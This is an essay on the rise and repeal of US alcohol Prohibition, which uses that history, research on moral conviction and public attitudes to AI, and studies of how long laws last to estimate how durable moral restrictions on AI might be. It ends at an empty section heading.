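# What the rise and repeal of alcohol Prohibition predicts about how long moral restrictions on AI will last

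## The temperance movement, National Prohibition and repeal

Many people want to restrict artificial intelligence (AI) on moral grounds, even where customers would gladly pay for what the restrictions forbid. Few such restrictions are old enough to show how long they last. National Prohibition in the United States is an older case, and the best-known moral restriction that a country has adopted and then undone. The country added a ban on the liquor trade to its Constitution in 1919. The ban took effect in January 1920 and lasted until its repeal in December 1933.

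A restriction on AI can limit content (what a system may write, say or draw) or conduct (what it may do). For example, a rule against sexual images restricts content, and a rule against posing as a human therapist restricts conduct. A legislature can impose either kind by law. A company can also impose either kind on its own product, and can drop it without a vote. Two kinds of AI product come up often in arguments over these rules. A companion chatbot is a program that converses as a friend, partner or confidant. An open-weight model is one that anybody can download and run on their own machines, where its maker no longer controls what it does.

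### The pledge and the Maine Law

Colonial Americans drank heavily and believed alcohol was good for them. Aaron and Musto (1981), in *Alcohol and Public Policy*, describe a day with wine at breakfast, breaks for "bitters" at eleven and four, beer or cider at lunch, and toddies in the evening. Magistrates punished drunkenness but blamed it on the drinker rather than on alcohol.

After the Revolution, whiskey became cheap and plentiful. Western farmers distilled their grain because a horse could carry six times as much of it in liquid form. By the most cautious estimate, yearly consumption of hard liquor rose from 2.5 gallons per person in the early 1790s to almost 5 in 1810; other estimates go as high as 10. Grogshops, which sold little besides drink, replaced the colonial taverns, where a keeper of some social standing had served food and watched the customers.

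In a 1785 tract, the physician Benjamin Rush, a signer of the Declaration of Independence, described hard liquor as a poison that destroys the drinker's self-control, and total abstinence from it as the only cure. Farmers in New York State who had read the tract founded a temperance society in 1808. In 1826 clergymen founded a national one, the American Society of Temperance, and promoted a pledge to give up hard liquor. By 1835 about 1.5 million of the country's 13 million people had taken the pledge. The next year radicals extended it to beer and wine, which Rush had tolerated, and many members left. New York's societies lost 100,000 of their 220,000 members in three years.

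The pledge left the sellers in business, and reformers came to think they could not persuade sellers to quit. From 1838 the reformers petitioned legislatures, and by 1855 most states had passed some kind of control. Some adopted local option, which lets a town or county vote on whether to ban alcohol sales. Others charged sellers a licence fee of $100 to $500. Massachusetts set a minimum purchase of fifteen gallons, and opponents objected that it left the rich free to drink.

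Maine went furthest. On 2 June 1851 its governor signed a ban on making alcoholic drink, selling it or keeping it for sale anywhere in the state. Neal Dow, the mayor of Portland, and an ally, James Appleton, had campaigned for two decades to get it. Within four years a dozen more states had followed, according to American Heritage's *The First Prohibition Law*. The Maine Law made an exception for medicinal and industrial alcohol. In 1855 Portland's Irish workers learned that Dow had stored $1,600 worth of liquor at city hall. He meant it for doctors but was not an authorised purchaser. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why Was Maine the First State to Try Prohibition?*, 3,000 people stormed the building, Dow ordered the militia to fire, and one person died. Maine repealed the law in 1856 and passed it again in 1858.

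Elsewhere the laws fell almost as fast as they had spread. A state-by-state list, *Enactment of State Prohibition Laws, 1851-1924*, shows that six of the thirteen laws were gone by 1858. Legislatures repealed them in Delaware, Minnesota and Nebraska, courts struck them down in New York and Indiana, and Iowa's law ended in stages. Aaron and Musto count only five "dry" states (dry means under prohibition or in favour of it, and "wet" means the opposite) left in 1863. The list implies seven, partly because it gives Connecticut's law eighteen years and they give it two. By 1880 only Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont were still dry.

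### Home protection and the second wave

In 1873 women in Ohio began to kneel, sing and pray in front of saloons to make them close. In Cincinnati they besieged one saloon for two weeks and pointed a locomotive headlight at its doors. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU), founded in 1874, grew out of this crusade and campaigned in the name of "home protection". Its best-known leader, Frances Willard, expanded its work to prison reform, labour disputes and women's rights. It also won a higher age of consent, which had been ten in twenty states.

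Many drys understood their cause as "home protection". Temperance tracts and plays repeatedly depicted the husband who beat his wife and left his children in poverty. But the drys put most of the blame on the seller, and Aaron and Musto think historians have been too quick to call this paranoia. Brewers owned or controlled nearly 80% of all saloons. They lent saloonkeepers the money for licences, fixtures and stock, and a keeper who owed a brewer money and faced many competitors had to sell as much as possible. At a dealers' convention in Ohio in 1874, one delegate recommended treating boys to drinks, since the nickels would come back as dollars once the boys had acquired the taste. The trade also had political power. Of the 24 aldermen New York City elected in 1890, 11 kept saloons. Drys concluded that the industry had largely created the appetite for drink, and that a sober generation would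 grow up if the industry were removed.

The WCTU pressed for temperance lessons in schools, and by 1901 every state required them, as the historian J. S. Blocker reports in Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, an essay first published in 2006. Some of what pupils learned was false, such as the claim that alcohol burns the skin off the throat. Supporters also had motives other than protection. Dow was hostile to Irish immigrants, and *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict* (García-Jimeno, 2011) notes that Southern Democrats valued prohibition as another means of controlling Black people.

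A second wave of state laws came in the 1880s. Three-quarters of the states fought over prohibition during the decade, but only six enacted it. Kansas put a ban into its constitution in 1880, and North and South Dakota voted for one on becoming states in 1889. Maine moved its existing law into its constitution, while Iowa and Rhode Island brought back laws they had dropped. Rhode Island dropped its law again after three years. Iowa began to license sellers in 1893, which suspended its ban in practice, and South Dakota repealed its ban in 1896. After New Hampshire and Vermont followed in 1903, bans remained in effect only in Maine, Kansas and North Dakota.

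In 1893 South Carolina began selling liquor through public dispensaries. A state board supplied 146 of them, which replaced 613 saloons and brought in about half a million dollars a year. Officials took bribes from distillers, and the state abolished the system in 1907. Prohibitionists took its failure as proof that measures short of a full ban could not work.

### The Anti-Saloon League

Prohibitionists had also tried running their own party. The Prohibition Party, founded in 1869, won 270,000 votes in 1892 but less than half that in 1896, after members who wanted an alliance with farmers and labour walked out. By 1905 the Anti-Saloon League, which ran no candidates, had replaced it as leader of the movement.

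The Anti-Saloon League began in Oberlin, Ohio, in 1893 and became a national force after 1895, according to Ohio State University's *Anti-Saloon League*. It worked through the churches to organize voters who cared about one issue, and it offered their votes to whichever major-party candidate would vote dry. Where the parties were close, a small number of votes was enough. In a district that divides 51 to 49, the result reverses if two voters in every hundred change sides. García-Jimeno attributes the drys' success to this ability to swing close elections. They were not a majority at first, but Republicans and Democrats were often so evenly matched that the temperance vote could decide a local election. In the one-party South, it could decide contests inside the Democratic Party.

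The League did not ask its members to abstain or care whether its candidates drank. One legislator told a League official that he was no better a Christian than the year before and drank just as much, but would stand with the League if it supported him. Opponents could expect a flood of telegrams, attacks in the dry press and private investigators looking into their lives, according to *Going Dry*, from the National Endowment for the Humanities. Smithsonian magazine's *Wayne B. Wheeler* quotes the League's founder, Howard Russell, as saying that it existed "for the purpose of administering political retribution".

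The temperance movement progressed from local option to state prohibition and then to national prohibition. In 1900 no more than 15% of counties were under some form of prohibition. Just before the national amendment, almost 80% were, according to García-Jimeno. The third wave of state laws began with Georgia and Oklahoma in 1907. Nine states were dry by 1913 and 23 by 1916. Voters had directly approved the ban in 17 of those 23.

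People could still drink legally in many dry places, however. Only 13 states had what Americans called a bone-dry law. Many other dry states let residents import a fixed amount of alcohol each month or ferment their own wine, and local bans usually prohibited sales but not drinking. Drinkers in dry places ordered alcohol by mail. Federal law protected those shipments until 1913, when Congress passed the Webb-Kenyon Act over President Taft's veto and banned shipments that violated the receiving state's law.

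That success encouraged the League to open its campaign for a constitutional amendment the same year. In 1914 the House of Representatives voted 197 to 190 in favor, short of the two-thirds an amendment needs. In December 1917 the House passed the amendment with only a few votes to spare. The parties split almost identically, with 140 Democrats and 138 Republicans in favor and 64 Democrats and 62 Republicans against. The war with Germany explains little of the result, although it had weakened the German-American brewers' lobby. Of the drys' 25 referendum victories between 1914 and 1918, 16 came before the United States entered the war.

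### What the law banned and what it allowed

The thirty-sixth of the forty-eight states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment on 16 January 1919, and the ban took effect a year later. The amendment's text, reproduced in Constitution Annotated's *Eighteenth Amendment* (2022), banned the manufacture, sale, transport, import and export of "intoxicating liquors" for drinking. It gave Congress and the states "concurrent power" to enforce the ban. It did not define "intoxicating" or mention buying, owning or drinking alcohol.

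Congress passed the Volstead Act over President Wilson's veto in October 1919. The law, formally U.S. Congress' *National Prohibition Act* (1919), defined intoxicating liquor as any drink with at least half of one per cent alcohol by volume, which included beer and wine as well as spirits. Brewers had expected beer of moderate strength to stay legal, as Blocker notes in Skeptic, and the legislators who ratified the amendment had done so without seeing the definition.

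The Volstead Act banned both possession of and trade in liquor, except where it specifically allowed them. It also banned liquor advertising and the sale of equipment or recipes for making drink illegally. A first conviction for making or selling liquor carried a fine of up to $1,000 or up to six months in prison, and a later conviction carried up to five years. Reflecting the drys' concern for families, the act let anyone injured by a drunken person, including a wife or child who lost their means of support, sue whoever had unlawfully sold the drink.

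The exceptions were wide:

- People could keep liquor at home for themselves, their families and their guests, though they had to be able to prove that they had acquired it lawfully. Officers could not get a warrant to search a private home unless someone was selling liquor or running a business there.
- Clergy could obtain wine for sacraments and similar rites.
- A physician with a permit could prescribe spirits as medicine, up to a pint per patient every ten days.
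- Households could make "nonintoxicating cider and fruit juices" for their own use.
- Factories could make and use industrial alcohol under permit, and brewers could sell "near beer" from which they had removed the alcohol.

Neither the amendment nor the act made drinking a crime. It is uncertain how far the League wanted this. According to an encyclopedia entry, *National Prohibition Act (1919)*, Congress allowed private possession over the League's objections. But Aaron and Musto describe prohibitionists who resented any suggestion that they meant to police private conduct, and who believed that the taste for drink would fade once the saloons closed. Congress did not prepare for a long fight. It gave the Treasury about $2 million for the first year, enough for some 1,500 agents, and expected the states to do most of the enforcement.

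### Repeal and what survived it

Americans drank less under the new law, though far more than its sponsors had hoped, and some states soon stopped helping to enforce it. Maryland never passed an enforcement law, and New York repealed its own in 1923, followed by Montana in 1926, Wisconsin in 1929 and Massachusetts in 1930. Still, few people expected repeal of the national ban. Herbert Hoover, who supported Prohibition, won the presidency in 1928, and that year's elections left supporters of the amendment with 80 of the 96 Senate seats and 43 of the 48 governorships. The lawyer Clarence Darrow, a prominent opponent of the ban, called repeal "pure nonsense" because any thirteen states could block it. As late as 1929, the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst, another opponent, thought repeal was out of the question. The winning essay in a contest his papers ran proposed only to reclassify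 beer as non-intoxicating.

The Depression then gave the wets a new argument, that a legal trade would bring jobs and tax revenue. In 1932 nine more states repealed their enforcement laws, eight of them by referendum, and Franklin Roosevelt won the presidency on a promise of repeal. Congress proposed the Twenty-First Amendment in February 1933. It sent the amendment to elected state conventions instead of the legislatures, where the League was strongest, so that voters could choose between wet and dry slates of delegates. Nine days after taking office in March, Roosevelt asked Congress to legalise beer, and Congress did so the same month. Voters in the convention elections favoured repeal by about three to one. In Michigan, where the drys had won by 207,000 votes in 1919, the wets won by 547,000.

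The thirty-sixth state ratified the Twenty-first Amendment on 5 December 1933. The Supreme Court later held that pending federal prosecutions under the Eighteenth Amendment, including cases on appeal, had to be dropped, but that final convictions stood.

Repeal returned liquor policy to the states, and some kept prohibition. García-Jimeno counts six that did: Alabama, Kansas, Mississippi, North Carolina, North Dakota and Oklahoma. Aaron and Musto count seven, five of which exempted beer. Another twelve states allowed liquor only for drinking at home, and the remaining 29 allowed bars to sell it by the glass. Between 1933 and 1935 fifteen states gave themselves a monopoly on selling liquor, as South Carolina had done forty years earlier. Many of them were so short of money that they stocked their shops on credit from the distillers, and they soon had a stake in selling more.

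Most states took licensing away from towns and counties and gave it to state boards. The new rules limited opening hours and banned sales on Sundays and election days. They also outlawed the "tied house", a saloon that a brewer owned or financed, which had been one of the prohibitionists' main complaints. The last state to repeal its prohibition law did so in 1966, and some counties are still dry.

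## What makes a restriction moral rather than evidence-based

After repeal, Americans came to remember Prohibition as an attempt to "legislate morals". According to *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism*, the Cooperative Commission on the Study of Alcoholism used that phrase and noted that people took repeal as evidence that the attempt had failed. Calling a law moral can mean that its supporters think the forbidden thing is wrong in itself, or that they had no evidence of harm. Alcohol illustrates why supporters can think something is wrong in itself and still have evidence that it causes harm.

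### Three tests of moral conviction

Psychologists define moral conviction by how people experience an attitude. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) describes it as an attitude that a person traces to a fundamental distinction between right and wrong and regards as true for everyone. Authorities and peers have comparatively little power to change it. An attitude can be strong without being a moral conviction, as when someone cares intensely about a tax rate but doesn't think the other side is doing wrong.

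Surveys look for moral conviction with three statements that opponents of something can accept or reject. Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023), in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, put them to Germans who opposed genetically modified food. Carried over to alcohol, they work like this:

- Consequence insensitivity means wanting a ban however great the benefits and however small the risks. A dry who would still close the breweries after doctors had shown beer to be harmless meets this test.
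- Quantity insensitivity means that the extent makes no difference. A dry meets this test if one licensed saloon in the state seems as wrong as a thousand.
- Universalism means that the thing is wrong even where everybody approves of it. A dry meets this test if wine at lunch is wrong in a French village where nobody minds.

Of the 636 Germans in the sample, 484 opposed modified food, and on average they agreed with 2.29 of the three statements. The 152 supporters saw opposite statements, such as that the food should be legal however great the risks, and agreed with an average of 1.42. Opponents were also more likely to say they would give five euros to a group on their own side (35%, compared with 24% of supporters). The donation question was hypothetical, but the Anti-Saloon League owed its power to a similar difference in commitment.

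The statements are an imprecise measure of absolutism, however. Respondents who only leaned towards opposition still agreed with an average of 1.97 of the three, and some of them probably agreed with statements more sweeping than their own views. People who are absolute about one issue can also weigh consequences on others. Two-thirds of the opponents would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one worker instead of five, compared with 79% of the supporters.

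### Motive, stated reason and evidence

People arguing about a restriction easily confuse three things: why its supporters want it, what reason the law gives, and whether the forbidden thing does harm. These can differ widely, as they do for genetically modified food in Europe. Many opponents would keep the ban whatever the benefits. The German law, which dates from 1990, works through strict safety requirements, so it is written in terms of risk. Yet Jauernig and colleagues report that Germany's academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, sees no scientific justification for the European rules.

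Prohibition's supporters had motives ranging from protecting wives and children to controlling immigrants and Black people. The Eighteenth Amendment does not include a reason for the ban. Neither these motives nor the amendment's wording can establish whether alcohol was harmful.

The distinction matters for a forecast because different events threaten the moral and evidence-based support for a restriction. New research can weaken a law based on a claim of harm, but it should have little effect on people who say that consequences are irrelevant. A court can strike down a law because its stated justification is bad, whatever its supporters feel. Voters can also stop supporting a ban while still thinking the banned activity is wrong. García-Jimeno's model of Prohibition allows for this by separating moral views from beliefs about enforcement.

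Laws can also produce some of the moral feeling that sustains them. *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes research in which people judged an identical act to be more immoral once they learned that it was illegal. The effect held even when the lawbreaker did not know about the law, and even when nobody had voted for the government that made it. This seems to conflict with the finding that authority has little influence on moral convictions. Perhaps the law sways only people who have no firm view yet. If so, a new restriction may gain some supporters simply because it is law, though Prohibition shows that this effect can be too weak to save a law.

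### Temperance as a symbol

The sociologist Joseph Gusfield gave the best-known account of temperance as a moral cause in *Symbolic Crusade* (1963). A year earlier, the historian Andrew Sinclair had described prohibition as a "rural evangelical virus". Aaron and Musto explain that Gusfield dropped the medical language and described a middle class defending the status it was losing. He placed temperance in what he called "expressive politics", where people act to express their feelings rather than to change who gets what. By extension, a symbolic law is one that people value because it affirms their way of life as the respectable one, whatever its effect on behaviour.

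Gusfield's account helps explain why many people who voted dry were not abstainers. Blocker, in Skeptic, cites a study of cookbooks and etiquette manuals which suggests that middle-class women, the most eager recruits to the cause, were cooking with liquor and serving it at meals. They wanted to control other people's drinking and thought their own blameless. By the universalism test, these voters had no moral conviction against alcohol as such. They disliked the saloon and the men who went there, and a law that closed saloons but let respectable families import their wine treated one way of life as better than another.

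If temperance was mainly symbolic, poor enforcement should not trouble its supporters much, since they got what they wanted when the law passed. But the law should be at risk of repeal when the group behind it loses the standing to say what is respectable.

Aaron and Musto admire Gusfield but think his influence has drawn attention away from what the drys said they wanted. They propose studying temperance both as a symbolic crusade and as a long organizing effort with "coherent, tangible goals". For example, the drys complained about brewer-owned saloons, and the states outlawed them after repeal, when the drys had lost. That is hard to explain if the complaint was only an expression of status anxiety.

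### The drys' evidence

Blocker makes the stronger case against the purely symbolic reading because he uses data on drinking and deaths. Between 1900 and 1913, annual American beer production rose from 1.2 billion to 2 billion gallons, and taxed spirits rose from 97 million to 147 million gallons. The population grew too, but annual consumption per person of drinking age still rose by nearly a third, to 2.6 gallons of pure alcohol, the highest level since the Civil War. In the early years of the century, liver cirrhosis killed about 15 in every 100,000 people a year, and doctors attributed the deaths of another 10 in every 100,000 adults to chronic alcoholism. Blocker calls this a real public health problem.

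Medical opinion had also turned against alcohol. Studies around 1900 classed it as a depressant and plausibly linked it with crime, mental illness and disease. The American Medical Association opposed its use as a drink and as a treatment.

Alcohol consumption per person hardly changed in the half-century before 1900, as beer replaced spirits, yet the second wave of state prohibition came in the 1880s. The later rise in consumption therefore helps explain why the drys won when they did, but not why the movement existed. Nor does a high death rate from heavy drinking show that beer of one per cent alcohol should be illegal. A tax or stricter licensing would also have been a response to cirrhosis. The drys replied that milder measures had already failed, an argument from experience that opponents could dispute by appealing to experience too.

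Many drys mixed evidence and condemnation so thoroughly that it is hard to say which came first. In *Alcohol and the Public Health*, a short address to doctors, Indiana's health commissioner J. N. Hurty (1915) reported that accidents had fallen by 34% among 5,000 workers at a Pennsylvania railway-car factory after the company threatened to replace men who visited drinking places. This evidence was relevant, but weak without a comparison factory. Hurty would evidently have held the same view without it. He also blamed alcohol for a quarter of all insanity, on the word of an unnamed "high authority", and then added, "Whether or not these figures are accurate does not here greatly matter". The address ends with a former governor's declaration that he hated the liquor traffic "as virtue hates vice".

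Other medical writers objected to this style of argument while accepting part of the case. *The Prohibition Craze in Texas* called the movement a "psychic epidemic" and the state's prohibition a failure, but agreed that the abuse of drink menaced public health. *The Effects of Indulgence in Alcohol*, published in the British journal *The Hospital* in 1919, just after ratification, said reformers' abuse had brought their cause into contempt and asked for a dispassionate survey of the facts.

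Scientific Temperance Instruction, the WCTU's programme of school lessons, was the clearest case of a moral claim presented as science. Half the country's school districts required a textbook that described liquor as invariably an addictive poison. The word "invariably" marks the claim as moral, because an evidence-based claim would have allowed for differences in dose and person, and many adults drank every week without becoming addicted. Blocker notes that teachers tended to think the lessons neither scientific nor temperate. After 1906 schools merged them into general hygiene lessons, which focused more on the environment than on individual habits.

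A moral restriction can also have evidence behind it. Supporters of Prohibition, the standard example, had real evidence that heavy drinking was common, rising and deadly, though some exaggerated it and some would have ignored it had it shown the opposite. The evidence did not save the law, and voters chose repeal in 1933 even though alcohol still damaged livers.

### How much opposition to AI is moral

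Drink became a moral issue over several decades, between the colonial era and the Maine Law. In *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2026) call it moralization when concepts and practices acquire moral attributes they did not have before. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Oldemburgo de Mello, Inzlicht and colleagues (2026) asked whether this is happening to AI. The latest version of their working paper contains four sets of studies.

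Psychologist Michael Inzlicht and his co-authors first studied moral language in American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. The sample held 69,890 headlines, according to Inzlicht's summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence*. Headlines moralized AI about as much as genetically modified food and vaccines, though Inzlicht's summary ranks AI above both. Moral language surged after the launches of the image generator DALL-E and of ChatGPT, with the sharpest spike within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. But headlines show how journalists write, and journalists have their own reasons to worry about AI that can write.

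The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, among them art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% opposed it outright. Most of these opponents gave the absolutist answer on consequences, quantity and universalism. In an early version of the paper, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for AI art, AI companionship and legal AI, but not for the fourth application.

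These figures imply that moral opponents of AI are a minority. If "most" means more than half, they make up at least 3% of the public for the least opposed use and at most 44% for the most opposed one. In his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Inzlicht also writes that the people who moralize AI are few "despite how loud they are". Opposition to modified food was more widespread in the United States. *Climate solution or corporate co-optation?* reports a 2016 survey in which 45% of the whole sample rejected it under any conditions. The drys were also a minority at first, so moral opponents of AI might still win laws against it.

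Answers about different uses of AI tended to go together, so someone who condemns AI art is more likely than others to condemn AI in the courtroom. The researchers fitted a structural equation model, a statistical method that checks how many underlying attitudes are needed to account for a set of answers, and found that a single attitude explained the answers best. When they asked opponents for their reasons, those who moralized AI mostly gave practical ones. Inzlicht concludes that these people are expressing a gut feeling in whatever practical terms are available.

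That conclusion goes further than the data. A single underlying attitude could be a moral intuition, but it could equally be distrust of technology companies or a considered belief that AI is unreliable, since either would affect a person's view of every use. Research on other issues also counts against the idea that moral attitudes begin as intuitions. *Attitude moralization*, by Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt, reviewed two experiments and a field study and concluded that the process by which preferences become moral convictions is probably not intuitive. People can also have practical and moral reasons at once, as Hurty did.

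Another weakness of the survey answers is that respondents who said no benefit would change their view were predicting their reaction to benefits they had not yet seen. Many American supporters of Prohibition would presumably have said the same in 1919, and some of them voted for repeal fourteen years later.

The last study partly addresses this objection because it measured behaviour. The researchers invited earlier participants back after 75 or 573 days and gave them a grading task in which using AI would have been to their advantage. AI use was 42% lower for each standard deviation increase in a person's earlier moralization score. The attitude was therefore stable enough to predict a choice against their own interest, for some participants more than a year and a half later. But refusing to use something is different from voting to forbid it to others. The Anti-Saloon League built its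 majority from people who voted to forbid alcohol but did not abstain themselves.

### What makes a use of AI unacceptable

People who oppose AI in general still find some uses much worse than others. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) measured these differences for 100 uses in a sample of 589 Americans representative by sex, age and politics. Each participant saw twelve uses and ticked which of five qualities applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable each use was from 1 to 7. Ratings ranged from 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant to 1.31 for letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

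The researchers predicted the average rating of each use from a model fitted to the other 99. The five qualities accounted for 91.4% of the variation in these ratings, while risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6%. People's objections to AI are therefore not only about expected harm, though expected harm and benefit explain most of the variation.

Some of that accuracy may come from participants who ticked bad qualities for uses they already disliked. To guard against this, the researchers averaged the views of people who accepted a use with the views of people who rejected it, so that neither side's attitude could determine the result. The qualities then accounted for 46.6%. The two sides mostly agreed about which uses are risky (their ratings correlated at 0.69), but agreed much less about which uses bring any benefit (0.20).

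How much each quality mattered depended on who was using the AI. For personal uses, benefit mattered most, and the predicted rating was 2.7 points higher for a use that everybody thought beneficial than for one that nobody did. For uses by organizations, unnaturalness and dishonesty mattered most, and benefit had no statistically reliable effect. If the pattern carries over to politics, evidence of usefulness should soften opposition to AI companions and writing aids sooner than opposition to AI in courts or hiring.

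People who had used AI more rated the uses as more acceptable overall, though the correlation was modest at 0.22. For particular personal uses, the typical correlation was 0.34. Eriksson and colleagues surveyed people only once, so they cannot tell whether using AI makes people more tolerant or tolerant people use AI more. If use makes people more tolerant, opposition should shrink as AI spreads. But the participants did not approve of getting round the rules. They gave an average rating of 2.64 to forcing a personal AI to do things its makers had programmed it to refuse, and many called this risky and dishonest.

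### Four hard cases

The three tests were made for surveys about food and similar products, and they give odd results for some restrictions on AI.

Many opponents of nonconsensual AI-made sexual images of real people would presumably meet all three tests. They would want a ban whatever pleasure the images gave, would think even one image wrong, and would still object in a country where everybody approved. But these images also have an identifiable victim. The consequence test requires respondents to imagine a harmless version of the act, which is hardly possible here because using someone's body without consent is both the wrong and the harm. A ban on such images is moral in the psychologists' sense and is also supported by a claim of harm. If the person in the image is invented, there is no identifiable victim, and the case for a ban has to rest on something else.

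Restrictions on romantic chatbots for adults are closer to what people usually mean by moral restrictions. The user has consented, and any harm falls first on the user, as with alcohol. In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, 97% of those who rated a romantic relationship with an AI robot called it unnatural, the highest figure for any of the 100 uses. Most opponents of AI companionship in the early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* said that risks and benefits were irrelevant. But supporters of restrictions can also cite dependence or isolation, as supporters of Prohibition cited cirrhosis, and studies of users could test those claims.

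Objections to AI art divide into two kinds. One is that companies trained their systems on artists' work without paying for it and now undercut the same artists. Anyone who would drop this objection once the artists were paid does not meet the consequence test, however angry they are. The other is that art ought to come from people. *AI Contextual Information Shapes Moral and Aesthetic Judgements of AI-Generated Visual Art* starts from the long-standing view of art as a uniquely human means of expression, and no payment scheme would satisfy someone who holds that view strictly. A campaign against AI art that includes both groups will look more united than it is, because paying artists could satisfy only the first group.

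The tests are most misleading when applied to a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. A supporter who thinks a single such system could kill everyone will say that building one is as bad as building many, and that it is wrong even in a country where every citizen approves, since the danger would not stop at the border. Both answers count as signs of moral conviction, yet both follow from an ordinary calculation of risk. Only the consequence test separates supporters with a moral conviction from those worried about risk. Supporters who would lift the ban once scientists had shown the system to be safe have a view about evidence, even though the evidence consists of forecasts and arguments about something that does not yet exist. Those who would keep the ban anyway, because they think people should not make their own superiors, have a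 moral conviction.

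## What it means for a restriction to last, and how often laws do

People with a moral conviction do not expect to change their minds, but the restrictions they support can still end, and repeal is only one of the ways. The durability of a restriction is the time it stays both on the books and in effect. Four things can happen to it:

- It persists. Kansas put its liquor ban into its constitution in 1880 and still had it after the repeal of National Prohibition in 1933.
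- Lawmakers or voters repeal it. Alabama enacted prohibition in 1908 and had repealed it by 1911, according to a table of state laws by Beienburg.
- It erodes, losing its effect without repeal through exceptions, court rulings or lapsed enforcement. Federal law banned cannabis throughout Barack Obama's presidency, but his Justice Department took a lax stance, and *Persistent unilateral action* notes that the Trump administration did not depart from it.
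- Lawmakers replace it with a narrower rule. In March 1933 Congress legalised beer but left the ban on spirits in force until December.

A restriction can end in one place and survive in another. After the repeal of national Prohibition, many states replaced it with narrower rules, and some counties are still dry. A repealed restriction can also return, as Alabama's ban did in 1915.

Erosion is the hardest of the four to count. The political scientist Jordan Ragusa describes a borderline case in *Undoing Past Policies*. After winning the 2016 elections, Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, but they cut the penalty for going without insurance to $0. The requirement to have insurance stayed in the law, so a list of repeals would leave out this change.

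### Survival, hazard and half-life

Researchers use survival analysis to study how long laws last, much as epidemiologists often use it to study how long patients live with an illness. They record when each law in a group ends. Laws still in force when the study stops are useful too, because they have lasted at least until then.

The survival function, S(t), is the share of the laws still in force t years after enactment. The repeal hazard, h, is the chance that lawmakers repeal a law in a given year if it is still in force when the year begins. If the hazard is small and the same every year, then

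S(t) = exp(−ht)

The half-life, the time it takes for half the laws to end, is about 0.69 divided by the hazard. With a hazard of 2% a year, 82% of laws are left after ten years and 14% after a hundred, and the half-life is 35 years. With a hazard of 5%, the half-life is 14 years, about as long as National Prohibition lasted.

The formula assumes that lawmakers are as likely to repeal a fifty-year-old law as a new one, which is rarely true. If most repeals come early, a forecaster who applies the early rate to later decades will predict far too many repeals.

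### What happened after close referendums

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff has the broadest evidence on how long American policies last. He studied more than 800 state policies that voters had passed or rejected since 1900, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). Each vote came within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, usually 50%. He checked whether each policy, or some version of it, was in place in later years.

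Freitas-Groff used a regression discontinuity design to compare measures that barely passed with measures that barely failed. Comparing all passed and failed measures would be misleading, because popular policies are more likely to pass and also more likely to be in place decades later, whatever the result of one vote. Measures with 50.4% and 49.6% of the vote are about equally popular, and bad weather on election day might have reversed either result, but only the first becomes law. Over hundreds of such votes, the other differences should roughly cancel out, so any later gap between the two groups is the effect of passage.

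After a hundred years, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. Freitas-Groff estimates that passing a policy raised the chance that it was in place 20, 40 and 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. He found a similar pattern in smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums.

Many of the rejected policies were later in place because their supporters tried again. Most of these successes came within a few years or decades of the defeat.

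*Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023) explains that repeat votes complicate the method, because the situation some years after a close vote may reflect later votes as well as the first. Freitas-Groff's main estimate is therefore the effect of winning one vote when the losing side can try again. After correcting for repeat attempts, he estimates the effect of a successful campaign at around 60 points. The correction requires the strong assumption that winning on a later attempt has the same effect as winning on the first.

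Freitas-Groff also gives a half-life of about 50 years for the effect of passage, though the laws themselves last much longer. Immediately after the vote, the gap between policies that passed and policies that failed is 100 points, because all the winning policies become law and none of the losing ones do. Over a century, the gap shrank by a little over 20 points because some policies that had passed were lost, and by nearly 40 more because some that had failed were later adopted.

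Suppose one state narrowly votes for a ban and keeps it forever, while its neighbour narrowly votes the same ban down, adopts it ten years later and also keeps it forever. The outcome of the original vote affects policy for only ten years, even though both bans are permanent. Nearly 80% of the winning policies are still in place after a century, so their half-life must be well over a hundred years.

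That 80% probably overstates how durable policies are. Zach Freitas-Groff of Stanford IRISS counted a policy as in place if some version of it was, so he would have counted many restrictions that lawmakers had narrowed. He also worked from what he calls the "statutory history" of each measure, so a ban that the police had stopped enforcing would presumably still count.

### Fading attention

Freitas-Groff thinks the best explanation for why policies last is that people stop paying attention to them. A proposal tends to reach the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then falls back to normal, and few people care enough to reopen the question. Many policies therefore remain in force, or remain unadopted, "for reasons unrelated to the electorate's current preferences". He found no evidence that voters change their minds in response to a policy, or that policies build their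 own support, for example among the people who benefit from them.

Two findings support this explanation. The result of the vote stopped mattering sooner when the issue had received heavy news coverage before the campaign, and when the policy directly affected many people. These differences were modest, and they combine cases where lawmakers repealed a policy that had passed with cases where they adopted one that had failed. A policy's importance made no difference, whether Freitas-Groff rated it himself on a five-point scale or used official cost forecasts, so policies probably don't last merely because they are too trivial for anyone to repeal.

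Ragusa puts more weight on entrenchment. A new law creates groups with a stake in keeping it, and people resist losing a benefit they already have. This explains pensions and subsidies well, but it applies less well to a ban on a product, which doesn't provide anyone with regular payments. If fading attention is the main cause, a moral restriction should be safest when it inconveniences few people or when those people soon forget about it. A ban on something that millions of people want every week would be less secure, because they are regularly reminded of the law.

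### When Congress repeals laws

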